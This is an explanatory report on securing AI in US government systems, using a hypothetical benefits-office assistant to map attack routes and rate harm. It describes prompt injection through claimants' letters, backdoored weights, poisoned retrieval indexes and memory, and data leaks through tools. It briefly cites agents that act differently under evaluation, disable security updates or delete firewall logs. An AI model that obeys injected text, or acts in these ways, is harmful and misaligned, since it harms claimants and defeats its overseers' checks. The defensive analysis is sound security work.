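# Securing AI in Government Information Systems: The Enlarged Attack Surface and the Five Security Objectives

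## Government information systems and the five security objectives

A government information system is the data, software, hardware, people and procedures that a public body uses to collect, process and share information. Parts of such systems include a tax authority's filing portal and a benefits office's case system, along with the staff who use it and the rules they follow. Public bodies are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to these systems to score claims for fraud, summarise files, draft letters and sometimes carry out tasks from start to finish. Each addition creates new ways for an attacker or a mistake to cause harm. Securing AI in government means finding those ways and deciding what to do about them.

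Most of the terms used in securing government AI are older than the AI. US military and intelligence agencies settled years ago on five things that a secure system must provide: availability, integrity, authentication, confidentiality and nonrepudiation. The main federal statute on information security names only three of them. The difference matters little for an ordinary filing system, but it starts to matter when software acts on someone's behalf.

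### Systems, threats and controls

US rules define an information system broadly. The Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, defines one in its purchasing rules, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, as any distinct set of information resources organised to handle information, from collection to disposal. Title 44 of the U.S. Code, in the part that begins with *Definitions*, also requires an agency to protect systems that a contractor runs for it, so an agency that rents an AI model from a supplier must still protect the information that passes through it.

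A threat is anything that could harm the system, such as a thief or a burst pipe. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the harm happen, such as a password that a whole team shares. The Department of War's definition of cybersecurity risk combines threats, vulnerabilities and consequences. This is sensible because a weakness that nobody can reach, or that would hurt nobody if exploited, deserves little money.

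A control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces a risk. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, a collection of official US definitions, gives "safeguards" as a synonym. Its definition covers management rules, personnel checks and building security as well as software features. A rule that a second officer must approve every large back-payment is therefore a control, as encryption is.

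The attack surface is all the points at which someone could enter a system, influence it or take data out of it. A benefits office without AI already has a large one, including the public web form, the staff logins, the post room, the nightly data feed from the tax authority and the account that a software supplier uses for repairs. Someone can influence what the office pays without breaking a password, for example by posting a forged payslip.

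### The five objectives in a benefits office

Confidentiality means that only people with permission see the information. A benefits office breaches it when a clerk looks up a neighbour's medical evidence out of curiosity, or when a decision letter goes to a claimant's former address.

Integrity means that nobody alters or destroys information improperly. A fraudster who replaces a claimant's bank details with his own breaches it. A clerk who mistypes an income of 1,200 as 12,000 also breaches it, on any sensible reading of "improperly".

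Availability means people entitled to use the system can do so when they need it. If the case system fails the day before payments go out, claimants cannot pay their rent, even if every record in it is accurate and private.

Authentication means checking that a person or program is who or what it claims to be. The caseworker's card and PIN do this, as do the questions a call handler asks a claimant by telephone. A definition that Congress enacted in 2002, printed in the U.S. Code's *Information Security* (2011), referred to digital credentials that assure the identity of "users". That wording fits the card better than the telephone questions, and it does not mention programs that log in to other programs.

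Nonrepudiation means that someone who sent, received or approved something cannot credibly deny it later. For example, if an office has no record of a claimant's form, her stamped receipt proves that she submitted it before the deadline. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's security standards, publishes two different definitions. The first requires that the sender gets proof of delivery and the recipient gets proof of the sender's identity. The second, from the standards for digital signatures, requires that a third party can verify where the data came from by tracing it to the holder of a particular secret key. A digital signature identifies the key that signed a document, but it cannot show that the key's owner read the document first or was even present.

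### Where the list of five came from

A US National Security Agency (NSA) web page archived in 2008 traces the history of information assurance. The early discipline was communications security, which chiefly involved building encryption devices to keep messages confidential. Computers brought a second discipline, computer security. Neither could protect information on its own as it moved between storage, processing and transmission, so the two merged into information systems security. As networks grew larger and kept changing shape, the field expanded to include detecting and responding to attacks, and became known as "information assurance". NSA called the five objectives the pillars of information assurance and noted that cryptography mainly serves four of them, all except availability. That may partly explain why the list includes authentication and nonrepudiation, which cryptographers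 know how to supply.

Later documents copy the definition of information assurance in CNSSI 4009, the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets policy for military, intelligence and classified systems. The definition covers measures that protect information and information systems by ensuring the five objectives, including the means to restore systems through "protection, detection, and reaction capabilities". NIST's glossary entry *information assurance (IA)* reproduces this wording, and the committee kept it when it revised its own glossary in 2015.

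The same five objectives appear in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the rulebook for military purchasing. DFARS's *239.7101 Definition* covers information that is "entered, processed, transmitted, stored, retrieved, displayed, or destroyed", which includes every stage at which an AI model might handle a record. The definition now exists in two places, which matters to anyone checking a defence contract. DFARS's *239.7101 Definition* (2026) was still in the codified text as of the 7 May 2026 change, but since 1 February 2026 the Department of War has had its contracting officers work from replacement texts. The department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39* leaves the old subpart empty, and the companion deviation for Part 40 contains the same definition under a new number, 240.373-2.

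The department had officially dropped the term more than a decade earlier. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity* (2014), an instruction issued that March by the department's chief information officer, replaced "information assurance" with "cybersecurity" and cancelled the two main policy documents that bore the old name. But DFARS's *239.7102-1 General* (2026), part of the codified purchasing rules, still lists both documents among the policies that agencies must follow.

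According to *DoD Instructions Lead to Change in Cybersecurity Term* (2014), published in the Navy's technology magazine, CHIPS, the two terms "are not interchangeable" because cybersecurity also covers preventing damage and restoring systems. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the article quotes only the first sentence of the old definition, and the second sentence already provides for restoration. The newer definition keeps all five objectives and adds the prevention of damage and a longer list of communications equipment.

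### Why the statute names three

For federal agencies at large, Congress named three security objectives instead of five. Section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, which dates in its present form from December 2014, defines information security as protection against unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, in order to provide integrity, confidentiality and availability. The other two objectives fall under integrity, which "includes ensuring information nonrepudiation and authenticity". Agencies rate each of the three as low, moderate or high when they work out how much protection a system needs.

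Authenticity is not quite the same as authentication. Authenticity is a property of information, for example that a medical certificate really came from a particular doctor. Authentication, in the sense that matters for logins, is a check on whoever is asking for access. The definition Congress passed in November 2002 left authenticity within integrity and listed authentication separately, as a fourth objective. That definition had almost no effect, because it did not apply while another subchapter, with three objectives, was in effect. Under the present law, it makes most sense to treat the checking of users as a means to all three objectives, since an agency cannot stop unauthorised access without knowing who is asking for it.

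The Department of Defense's 2014 instruction requires an appropriate level of confidentiality, integrity and availability for all the department's electronic information. Its separate policy on "identity assurance" calls for strong identification and authentication and an end to anonymity on the department's systems.

### What an AI component is

An AI component is a model together with the data, prompts, indexes, tools and services it needs to work inside a larger system. The model is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules written by a programmer as in conventional software. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs on example data come close to the desired ones. Nobody can read the weights the way an auditor reads a payment rule, so an agency learns what its model does largely by trying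 it.

A predictive model takes in a set of facts and returns a number or a category. Given a claim's date, amount and history, it might return a fraud score of, say, 0.83. A wrong score can lead to an investigation of an honest claimant, which is serious, but the model can only produce scores. A person or another system has to act on them.

A language model takes in text, called its context, and produces text in response. The context for each response includes the agency's instructions, the caseworker's question, any documents, and the results of earlier steps. Often the system fills part of the context by retrieval, which means looking up stored documents and adding them before the model answers. Because the agency's instructions and a stranger's letter arrive in the same stream of text, prompt injection is possible, in which words in the letter get the model to follow an outsider's instructions.

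An agent is an AI system that plans steps and acts through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching records, sending an email or changing a case file. The same language model can be used in a drafting assistant or an agent, depending on what the agency connects to it. For example, a benefits agency might have an AI assistant that reads applicants' papers, retrieves case files, drafts decisions and can act on cases. A caseworker can catch mistakes in its drafts before they affect the claimant, but when the assistant can change a case file itself, some of its mistakes will enter the record before anyone has checked them.

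The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for its chapter on AI cover any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set, so the legal definition does not distinguish the fraud score from the agent. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), a project to adapt the government's catalogue of security controls to AI, is more useful to a security officer. NIST plans separate guidance for predictive models, generative assistants, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. It also treats training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as parts that need their own protection.

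Since the White House issued the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* on 29 September 2026, US executive agencies have written "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI. But Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both the old and new terms on agencies' websites and noted that the order reuses the existing legal definition of AI. Some official titles have changed, including that of the NIST project, which was called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" until October. The statute still uses "AI", as do the sections that follow.

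### Keeping the five apart when software acts

When a caseworker in an office without AI changes someone's bank details, she logs in and types the new account number, and the system stores her name beside the change. Her login both establishes who is acting and leaves evidence of who acted. An auditor loses very little by treating all of this as "integrity".

Now suppose the benefits assistant handles a letter, sent through the upload page in a claimant's name, asking for payments to go to a new bank account. The assistant reads the letter and calls the tool that edits cases, and the case system records the change under the assistant's own account. Integrity concerns whether the bank account number in the file is correct. Authentication concerns both whether the letter came from the claimant and whether the program calling the tool is really the agency's assistant, which require separate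 checks. Nonrepudiation concerns whether the agency can show a tribunal a year later who asked for the change, who approved it and which version of the assistant made it.

The office can pass some of these tests and fail others. The assistant may have logged in correctly, and the case system may hold exactly the number the assistant entered, but the letter may still be a forgery. Or the claimant may have asked for the change and now deny it, and the agency cannot use a log that names only "assistant" to show that she made the request.

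Authentication and nonrepudiation are worth assessing separately from integrity because their failures need different remedies. Restoring a record from backup will correct a wrong account number but will not create an approval that nobody gave, and a stronger login for the assistant will not protect against a forged letter. If an assessment records only an integrity failure, the security officer cannot tell which remedy to pay for. Still, section 3552 arguably covers all of these concerns already, one digital signature can serve integrity, authentication and nonrepudiation together, and NIST has framed its AI project around the three statutory objectives. Three headings would do almost as well for a fraud score that a caseworker reads and weighs herself.

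## Finding the new ways in when AI is added

The forged letter in the benefits office could change a bank account number only because somebody had connected the upload page, through the assistant, to the tool that edits cases. A security officer needs to find all such connections before she can judge which are dangerous. She lists every AI component, draws how data moves between these components and the rest of the system, and marks each trust boundary, where data passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Then she writes down who can put text or data into each input and what each output can trigger.

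### Listing the components and drawing the data flows

The list should begin with software the agency already owns. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI increasingly arrives inside existing systems and can be hard to spot, especially in products an agency has bought. For example, a routine update might add a "summarise" button to a document management system, and claimants' letters would then go to a model the security team didn't know about. Purchase records will not show this, so the officer has to ask each supplier which features use a model, where the model runs and whether the feature is on by default.

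A preliminary draft profile for NIST recommends that an agency's inventory of the AI it uses in cyber defence should include models, application programming interfaces (APIs, through which programs call each other), keys, agents, data, integrations and permissions. For the software inventory of other AI systems, it recommends only standard practice. The longer list suits a benefits office better, because a standard software inventory records a product and its version but often not which case files the product may open. The draft also recommends recording the origin of each dataset and any changes to it, since an unexplained change may be a sign of poisoning, which means planting or altering data that a model learns from or retrieves to change its behaviour or answers.

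*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) divides a system into environment, platform, model and data, and calls for an assessor to consider each risk against all four. The framework, produced at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, is a quick way to check a list of entry points for gaps. But its "data" category means data for training and tuning, so a claimant's letter has no obvious place in the framework. *SAFE-AI* also argues that if a model changes after it has processed sensitive information, the agency must assume that the information is now part of the model. An inventory should therefore record whether each model keeps learning from the agency's data.

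A list of parts should also show how they connect, because the danger usually comes from the connections. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires an inventory to cover the interdependencies and connectivity of its assets. A diagram can show each component as a box and each movement of data as an arrow, including the results that a tool returns to the model. Megas and colleagues suggest separating network traffic into four groups: traffic from staff, from ordinary automated processes, from AI, and from outside. This is useful because a nightly payment job contacts the same few machines each time, while an agent's requests vary with what it has just read.

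For a language model, the officer should draw trust boundaries based on who wrote the text, not where it is stored. They are easy to misplace because in an ordinary system she would draw one at the upload page and treat everything behind it as internal. A stranger's letter is still untrusted after a clerk scans it into the case file, and it crosses a boundary again each time the assistant reads it.

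The last two columns of the inventory list who can write to each input and what each output can trigger. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a severe test for the second of these. He advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a claimant may submit evidence and ask to change her bank account, but she may not approve the change herself. If the assistant can approve it while reading her letter, the officer has found a route that needs attention.

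She will have to repeat the exercise, because ETSI requires a fresh look at the threats whenever someone adds or changes a setting. Even a small change can create new threats, such as ticking a box that lets the assistant search the web.

### What each component adds

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* treats every component of an agent as widening the attack surface. Cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly published this guidance in May 2026. The attack routes below apply to most language-model systems, though a simple drafting assistant will have fewer.

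Documents are the most exposed input because anyone who can send one to the agency can get text to the model. Instructions delivered this way are called indirect prompt injection, and the sender needs no login. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers hiding such text in parts of a document that people do not see, so a caseworker may read the same letter without noticing it.

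The model file holds the weights. Whoever made or altered it can build in a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Some backdoors survive both further training by the buyer and extra safety training, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite. A matching digital fingerprint proves that the agency has the file its supplier released, but not that the file is harmless.

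A retrieval index is the collection the system searches for passages to put in the context. Someone who gets a document into it can influence the answers other people get about other cases. Vassilev and colleagues report an attack that needed only one poisoned document.

An agent's memory is the notes it keeps from one session and reads in a later one. An instruction from a letter can enter those notes and affect a different case weeks later. By then the letter is no longer in the context, so an investigator who checks only what the agent was reading at the time will not find the cause.

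Tools turn the model's text into actions, and their credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) give those actions the agency's authority. An outsider who lacks this authority can trick the assistant into using it for him, which makes the assistant a "confused deputy". A thief who copies a credential can skip the model and call the tool directly. Tools are also inputs, because their results go back into the model's context.

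Other software may put the model's output on a web page or run it as a command. If that software doesn't check the output first, harmful code can reach systems the model has no tool to access. Developers tend to check what users type more carefully than what their own assistant produces.

Serving software receives requests, runs the model and returns its answers. It has the same weaknesses as other servers, such as missing updates and exposed administration pages. An intruder who controls it may be able to read every context and change every answer. Outsiders can also slow it for everyone by sending requests designed to use as much computing power as possible.

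Suppliers can change a hosted model, or a component inside it, even when the agency changes nothing. These suppliers have their own suppliers, whose names may not appear in any of the agency's contracts. Attackers also publish tools and agents under names that resemble genuine ones and wait for developers or agents to pick the wrong one.

Staff who use unapproved AI tools create data flows that don't appear on the agency's diagrams. A caseworker who pastes a medical report into a public chatbot sends data outside the agency. If she then pastes the chatbot's summary into the case file, she brings in text from a model the agency has never assessed. AI News, a trade publication, links ETSI's inventory rule to finding this "shadow AI". Network logs and expense claims will reveal some of it, but asking staff what they use, without threatening to punish them, may reveal more.

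### Why the routes multiply

In conventional software, an input usually follows a fixed path. The address field on a claim form changes the address, and nothing typed there should be able to stop a payment. Each new field therefore adds roughly one route from input to action. A language model, however, receives all its inputs in one context and can choose among all its tools, so any input source may influence any action.

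In an illustrative count, the benefits assistant receives outside text from four sources: letters, emails, uploads and web pages. It can read three internal stores, which hold case files, payment records and its own notes from earlier sessions. It also has four tools, which let it update a case, send a letter, send an email or put a payment on hold.

Each of the four sources could influence each of the four tools, which gives 16 source-to-action routes. Text from any of the four sources could also lead the assistant to read any of three stores and leak what it finds through letters or email, the two tools that carry data out. That adds 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 leak routes.

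| Design (illustrative) | Source to action | Source to store to outbound tool |
|---|---|---|
| As first planned | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 |
| Without web pages | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 |
| Without sending email | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 |
| Without either | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 |

Dropping both features reduces the total from 40 to 18. If the agency will drop only one, email sending is the better one to drop because that removes 16 routes, while dropping web pages removes 10. The assistant could still read incoming email and draft replies for a caseworker to send. The agency can use the same arithmetic when a manager asks for another feature. A third outbound tool, such as text messaging, would add 16 routes to the original design.

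The figure of 24 depends on the assistant seeing only copies of web pages that other software has collected from addresses the agency chose. If the assistant could open any address itself, it could put a claimant's details into the address it requests, and the site's owner would receive them. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks that take data out this way. Web access would then be a third way for data to leave, and the figure would rise to 36.

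Counting routes this way is useful for design but measures danger poorly. The count gives a forged request to hold a payment the same weight as a harmless update to a case note, and it leaves out the model file, the serving software and the suppliers. It also misses delayed routes. If the agency stops taking in web pages today, text from last month's pages may still be in the assistant's notes. Requiring a caseworker to approve each payment hold may make a route much harder to use, but the route still exists, so the count does not change.

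### Sorting the risks by weakness and by attacker's goal

Once the officer has found the routes into the system, she needs to sort them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of AI agents into five groups, mostly by what is wrong with the system.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, or when someone else can impersonate the agent. The remedy for excess access is least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. Design and configuration risks come from how the agency set up its systems. For example, a system that checks permissions only at start-up may keep allowing actions the agency has since forbidden.

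Behaviour risks can arise without an attacker. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that is told to maximise uptime and turns off security updates because they cause restarts. Similarly, a benefits assistant told to clear the backlog might close every case that lacks a document. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services, where one component's mistake becomes another's input. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which component caused an action, perhaps because several agents each made part of the decision and the logs are very large.

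These five groups overlap a good deal, so they are more useful for deciding who should fix a problem than for counting problems. For example, the agencies illustrate behaviour risk with an agent that installs software updates and also deletes the firewall logs, because a malicious insider asked it to and its permissions allowed it. This is at least as much a privilege failure as a behaviour failure.

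Vassilev and colleagues, writing for NIST, first classify attacks by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability disrupts other people's use of the system, an attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants, and an attack on privacy extracts restricted information, including details of the model itself. For generative AI they add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs.

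They then ask what the attacker must control. For generative AI, the attacker may need to control some of the training data, the model, or the resources the model reads while running, or may need only the ability to send it queries. The inventory column that lists who can write to each input already contains most of the answer. A member of the public who posts a letter controls a resource, and a user of the agency's chatbot has query access.

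The taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy because one technique can serve several goals. An officer who writes only "prompt injection" in her risk register has therefore not recorded which of the three an attack could harm. In June 2025, NIST posted a notice that the page where the index of attacks begins contains an error, so anyone copying attack numbers from Vassilev and colleagues should check for a correction.

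This scheme has no separate headings for authentication and nonrepudiation. It also leaves accidents and conventional attacks on the computers that run the AI to other taxonomies. The Five Eyes groups fill some of these gaps, since privilege includes impersonation and accountability includes tracing who did what. It makes sense to label each route twice, once for the weakness and once for the goal. The route from an emailed instruction through the case files to an outgoing email would then be labeled "privilege" and "privacy", so the officer can see what to restrict and what she stands to lose.

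### How far ordinary cybersecurity will do

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems because they run on hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats. ETSI similarly treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity.

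Much of the component map supports the view that existing security practices apply to AI. Criminals stole credentials, exploited old server software and published look-alike packages long before agents existed, and security teams know how to deal with all three. Megas and colleagues reviewed each outcome in NIST's general cybersecurity framework and concluded that standard practices apply to many of the entries on securing AI systems.

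Prompt injection is harder to fit in. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form or other input and the database runs them. Both attacks work because data and instructions share a channel. David C considers the comparison dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix. Programmers can specify which part of a request is the command and which is data, and the database will never run the data. A language model has no such division, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. He calls such models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

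Both accounts give the same cause, and Vassilev and colleagues also concede that current defences do not offer full protection. But comparing prompt injection to SQL injection could mislead a busy officer into expecting to buy a fix for it. She should instead assume that some injections will succeed, and decide what the assistant may do with that in mind.

Unreadable weights are one of several AI features with no close counterpart in older software. According to Megas and colleagues, it can be impossible to predict how even a small change will affect a model without making the change and testing the result. The Five Eyes agencies warn that an agent may act differently when given the same prompt twice, or behave differently under evaluation, which makes tests less useful.

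The same agencies caution that the relevant standards are immature, that security tools for agents have gaps, and that rules designed for human staff do not always work for agents. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. As planned, the benefits assistant reads medical evidence and can stop somebody's income, so it falls outside that recommendation. An agency that builds it anyway should record its reasons.

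They are right that the existing security team should do the work. A separate AI security team would have to rebuild the supplier contacts, access records and incident procedures that the existing team has, and would probably pay too little attention to stolen passwords. But the existing checklist is not sufficient. Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors whose criteria come from conventional IT may miss threats specific to AI. The sensible arrangement is one inventory for the whole agency, with extra columns for the AI components.

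### Signs of a bad inventory

The most obvious sign of an inadequate inventory is a single row that reads "AI assistant", with a supplier's name and a renewal date. This may satisfy an auditor who wants to know whether the agency uses AI, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the contents of a letter could make the assistant stop a payment. An inventory that lists models but omits tools and credentials is only slightly better, because the tools determine most of what an attacker could do.

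An entry of "internal" in the column for who can write to an input is always worth checking. Case files are full of text from claimants, landlords, employers and doctors. If the inventory describes the case store as internal and therefore trusted, whoever filled it in was probably thinking about where the server is rather than who supplies the text.

Some faults show up only when the officer compares the inventory with the running system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend periodically checking the register of agents against those actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't registered. An unregistered agent may be a forgotten trial whose credentials still work. An inventory that lists only products with purchase orders almost certainly omits AI features in existing software and free tools that staff use. If a large office's inventory lists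 no unapproved tools, the most likely explanation is that nobody checked for them.

A reviewer can also check the inventory's dates. If it was last updated on the day the assistant was approved, and the settings have changed since, the diagram is out of date. A reviewer with ten minutes can ask the system's owner which tools the assistant can use while reading a letter from a member of the public. An owner with a good inventory can answer from it without telephoning the supplier.

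## Rating the harm to the public body and the people it serves

A route that lets a stranger's letter trigger a payment hold deserves more protection than one that lets it add a harmless case note. US federal agencies rate the potential harm at one of three impact levels, defined in NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004). Federal agencies must use the standard except for classified information and national security systems, and state and local governments may use it. NIST lists no later version.

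### Low, moderate and high

The security officer asks what harm she would expect if the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, and answers for each one separately.

| Level | Expected harm | Effect on the agency's work | Harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Main functions continue, noticeably less effectively | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Main functions continue, much less effectively | Significant, without death or life-threatening injury |
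| High | Severe or catastrophic | At least one main function stops | Severe or catastrophic, involving death or life-threatening injury |

Damage to property and financial loss follow the same scale, from minor to major. NIST joins these examples with "or", so harm to individuals can justify a high rating even if the agency keeps operating normally. The standard specifies no sums of money or numbers of people, so two careful agencies can rate the same loss differently.

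The scale does not suit a benefits agency well. In the standard's examples, severe harm to individuals involves only death or life-threatening injury, but most people would say that a family evicted after being wrongly refused benefits had also suffered severe harm. An officer could still argue for a "high" rating, since the examples are not exhaustive. Her case will be stronger if she can show how losing the money would endanger someone, such as a claimant who could no longer pay for heating or medicine.

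The rating measures how bad a failure would be, and the likelihood of failure is considered later. NIST (2021), a copy of a 2008 guide to choosing ratings, treats the level of harm as generally independent of any safeguards that would reduce it. Otherwise an agency could cite a safeguard to justify a lower rating, then use the lower rating to justify dropping the safeguard.

### The notation and the highest-rating rule

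The officer starts with each type of information in the system and writes its security category (SC) like this:

SC = {(confidentiality, x), (integrity, y), (availability, z)}

Each letter stands for low, moderate or high. Confidentiality can also be "not applicable" for information that is already public, such as a leaflet on how to claim. That exemption never applies to a whole system, because its passwords and settings always need some protection.

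For each objective, the system then gets the highest rating of any information in it. This rating is a minimum, and people who know the system can raise it. NIST gives the example of a power plant that supplies a military installation. Its sensor data is rated {n/a, high, high} and its office paperwork is rated low on all three objectives, so the system is rated {low, high, high}. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because they think a leak of system-level information would do more harm than the ratings of the two data types suggest.

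NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006) applies the same rule to the whole system, which takes the highest of its three ratings. That level determines which of three standard sets of controls the agency must start from. The rule is blunt, because a system with a single high rating starts from the high set for all three objectives. NIST justifies it by arguing that a breach of one objective usually spreads to the others, as when a thief uses a stolen password first to read a file and then to change it. Agencies may tailor the set to their system, which removes some of the excess controls.

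An officer can start from the levels that *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008) suggests for most of the information the US government holds. Identity records and the evidence of age, disability, family or means that supports a claim start at moderate for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Payment records start at moderate for integrity and low for the other two.

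Some of the other suggestions are hard to defend. Unemployment, housing and food assistance information all start at low for every objective the guide rates, and Stine and colleagues expect improper changes to unemployment or housing records to have "at most, a limited adverse effect" on individuals. Yet such a change could leave a tenant unable to pay rent. In practice, the highest-rating rule hides the problem, because a housing benefit system also holds identity records, which raise its rating to moderate. The guide's suggestions are only a first step, and it warns auditors against treating them as a definitive checklist.

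### Giving authentication and nonrepudiation their own line

FIPS 199 follows the statute in placing authenticity and nonrepudiation under integrity, but it defines a loss of integrity as unauthorised modification or destruction. An approval that a caseworker later denies giving changes no data, so this kind of failure can easily drop out of the rating. NIST allows agencies to add "security designators" of their own, and the officer can use that permission to write a second line under the official one:

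Supplement = {(authentication, x), (nonrepudiation, y)}

For authentication, she considers the worst an impostor could do with the most powerful account, whether it belongs to a person or a program. For nonrepudiation, she considers what would happen if the agency could not prove who sent, approved or ordered something.

The second line also helps check the first. Integrity should never rate below nonrepudiation, since the legal definition of integrity includes nonrepudiation. Authentication should not rate above all three official objectives, because an impostor does harm by reading, changing or blocking something. If it does, one of the official ratings is probably too low. The second line therefore does not change the system's overall level and matters only for choosing controls. NIST's 2006 standard already separates authentication and nonrepudiation at that stage, listing identification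 and authentication apart from audit and accountability among its seventeen areas of minimum requirements. The identification and authentication area also covers programs that act on a user's behalf.

### Who bears the loss

The stakeholders in a benefits system are the people and bodies that lose something when it fails. The officer can list their losses without yet estimating them in money.

| Stakeholder | Typical losses |
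|---|---|
| The agency itself | Cost of recovery, legal costs, lost work, public trust |
| Residents | Missed payments, exposed records, wrongful decisions |
| Staff | Overtime on the backlog, blame for decisions they did not make |
| Other agencies | Their own errors after relying on a wrong record |
| Contractors | Damages, repair work, lost contracts |
| Taxpayers | The bill for both the fraud and the repairs |

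The agency's losses and the residents' losses need separate columns in the notes because they can differ greatly in size. For privacy breaches, NIST lists harms to individuals, such as blackmail, identity theft, discrimination and emotional distress, and harms to the organisation, such as paperwork, financial loss, damaged reputation and legal penalties.

An officer who counts only the agency's own losses will underrate the failures that hurt residents most. A shop that leaks its customers' details will lose some of them to other shops, so it suffers some of the harm too. A disability claimant usually has no other agency to apply to, so the agency can treat her badly without losing her. If it wrongly holds her payment, its spending even falls until she appeals.

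FIPS 199 gives harm to individuals the same weight as harm to the organisation. But Stine and colleagues define an "individual" as a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, while noting that agencies may extend privacy protections to others. A benefits agency should count harm to every claimant, since a failed payment can leave someone with temporary status just as hungry. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), an early working draft of a replacement for the 2008 guide, would have agencies consider the problems a security failure could cause individuals when choosing a rating.

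### What changes when AI is added

A language model usually needs a retrieval index, which may gather records that used to be kept apart. NIST warns that information can be harmless in isolation but highly sensitive in bulk or in combination. A clerk in the old system opened one file at a time, but someone who gets into the index could ask for every claimant who lives alone and has dementia. Context also matters, because leaks of the same kinds of data can do very different harm. NIST's 2024 draft compares three lists with identical fields for name, address and telephone number: newsletter subscribers, people who have claimed retirement benefits, and undercover police officers.

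An AI component may also reach systems that matter more than anything it stores. For simplicity, FIPS 199 rates information and leaves out running programs, on the assumption that the information adequately represents the worst case. That is reasonable for a filing system but much less so for an agent, which could store nothing and still stop thousands of payments with one credential. The problem is partly fixed by the 2008 guide, in which NIST tells agencies to consider the sensitivity of every system to which access could lead. A workable rule is that a component with read access to another system takes on that system's confidentiality rating, and one with write access takes on its integrity rating. Because one route into a high-rated system is enough to raise the component's rating, this exercise differs from counting routes.

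Repeating an error across many cases also changes the rating. An assistant that misapplies a rule may get every case wrong before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker who misunderstands it gets only her own cases wrong. Stine and colleagues expect errors in very large benefits databases to cause many people financial hardship at once, and correcting them to seriously disrupt the agency. FIPS 199 has no rule for adding up many small harms, but more errors also make a very bad outcome more likely. If, for illustration, one wrongful hold in 5,000 endangers a claimant's life and the cases are independent, ten wrongful holds carry about a 0.2% chance of at least one such case, and 5,000 carry about a 63% chance. An officer should therefore expect a harm from an assistant that she could reasonably disregard for one caseworker.

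Finally, staff may treat the system's output as a decision. According to NIST, the worst integrity failures mostly happen when someone acts on altered information or passes it on. A draft's potential harm therefore depends on how caseworkers use it. If they sign nearly every draft within seconds and rarely edit them, the officer should rate the drafts as decisions, even if the procedure manual calls them something else.

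### Rating the benefits assistant twice

Suppose some of the invented agency's claimants are disabled people with no other income. In the first version, the assistant can read and draft but cannot change a record or send anything. In the second version, it can also put a payment on hold. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Objective | Read-only drafting aid | With power to hold payments |
|---|---|---|
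| Confidentiality | Moderate | Moderate |
| Integrity | Moderate | High |
| Availability | Low | Moderate |
| Overall level | Moderate | High |
| Authentication (supplement) | Moderate | High |
| Nonrepudiation (supplement) | Low | Moderate |

Confidentiality stays at moderate because the power to hold payments exposes no new information. Adding an email tool would make a leak more likely, but a leak of the same files would do the same harm. However, if the index includes the addresses of claimants hiding from violent partners, a leak could lead to someone's death, and both versions should rate high for confidentiality. The agency could reduce the potential harm by leaving those files out of the index.

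The integrity rating rises because a false instruction or a repeated mistake can now stop someone's income directly. For disability benefits, Stine and colleagues accept a high rating where a wrongly reduced payment could threaten life. The moderate rating for the drafting aid is the most debatable entry in the table, since a bad draft can also lead to a wrongful refusal. It depends on caseworkers actually making the decisions. If they merely sign the drafts, integrity should be rated high in both columns.

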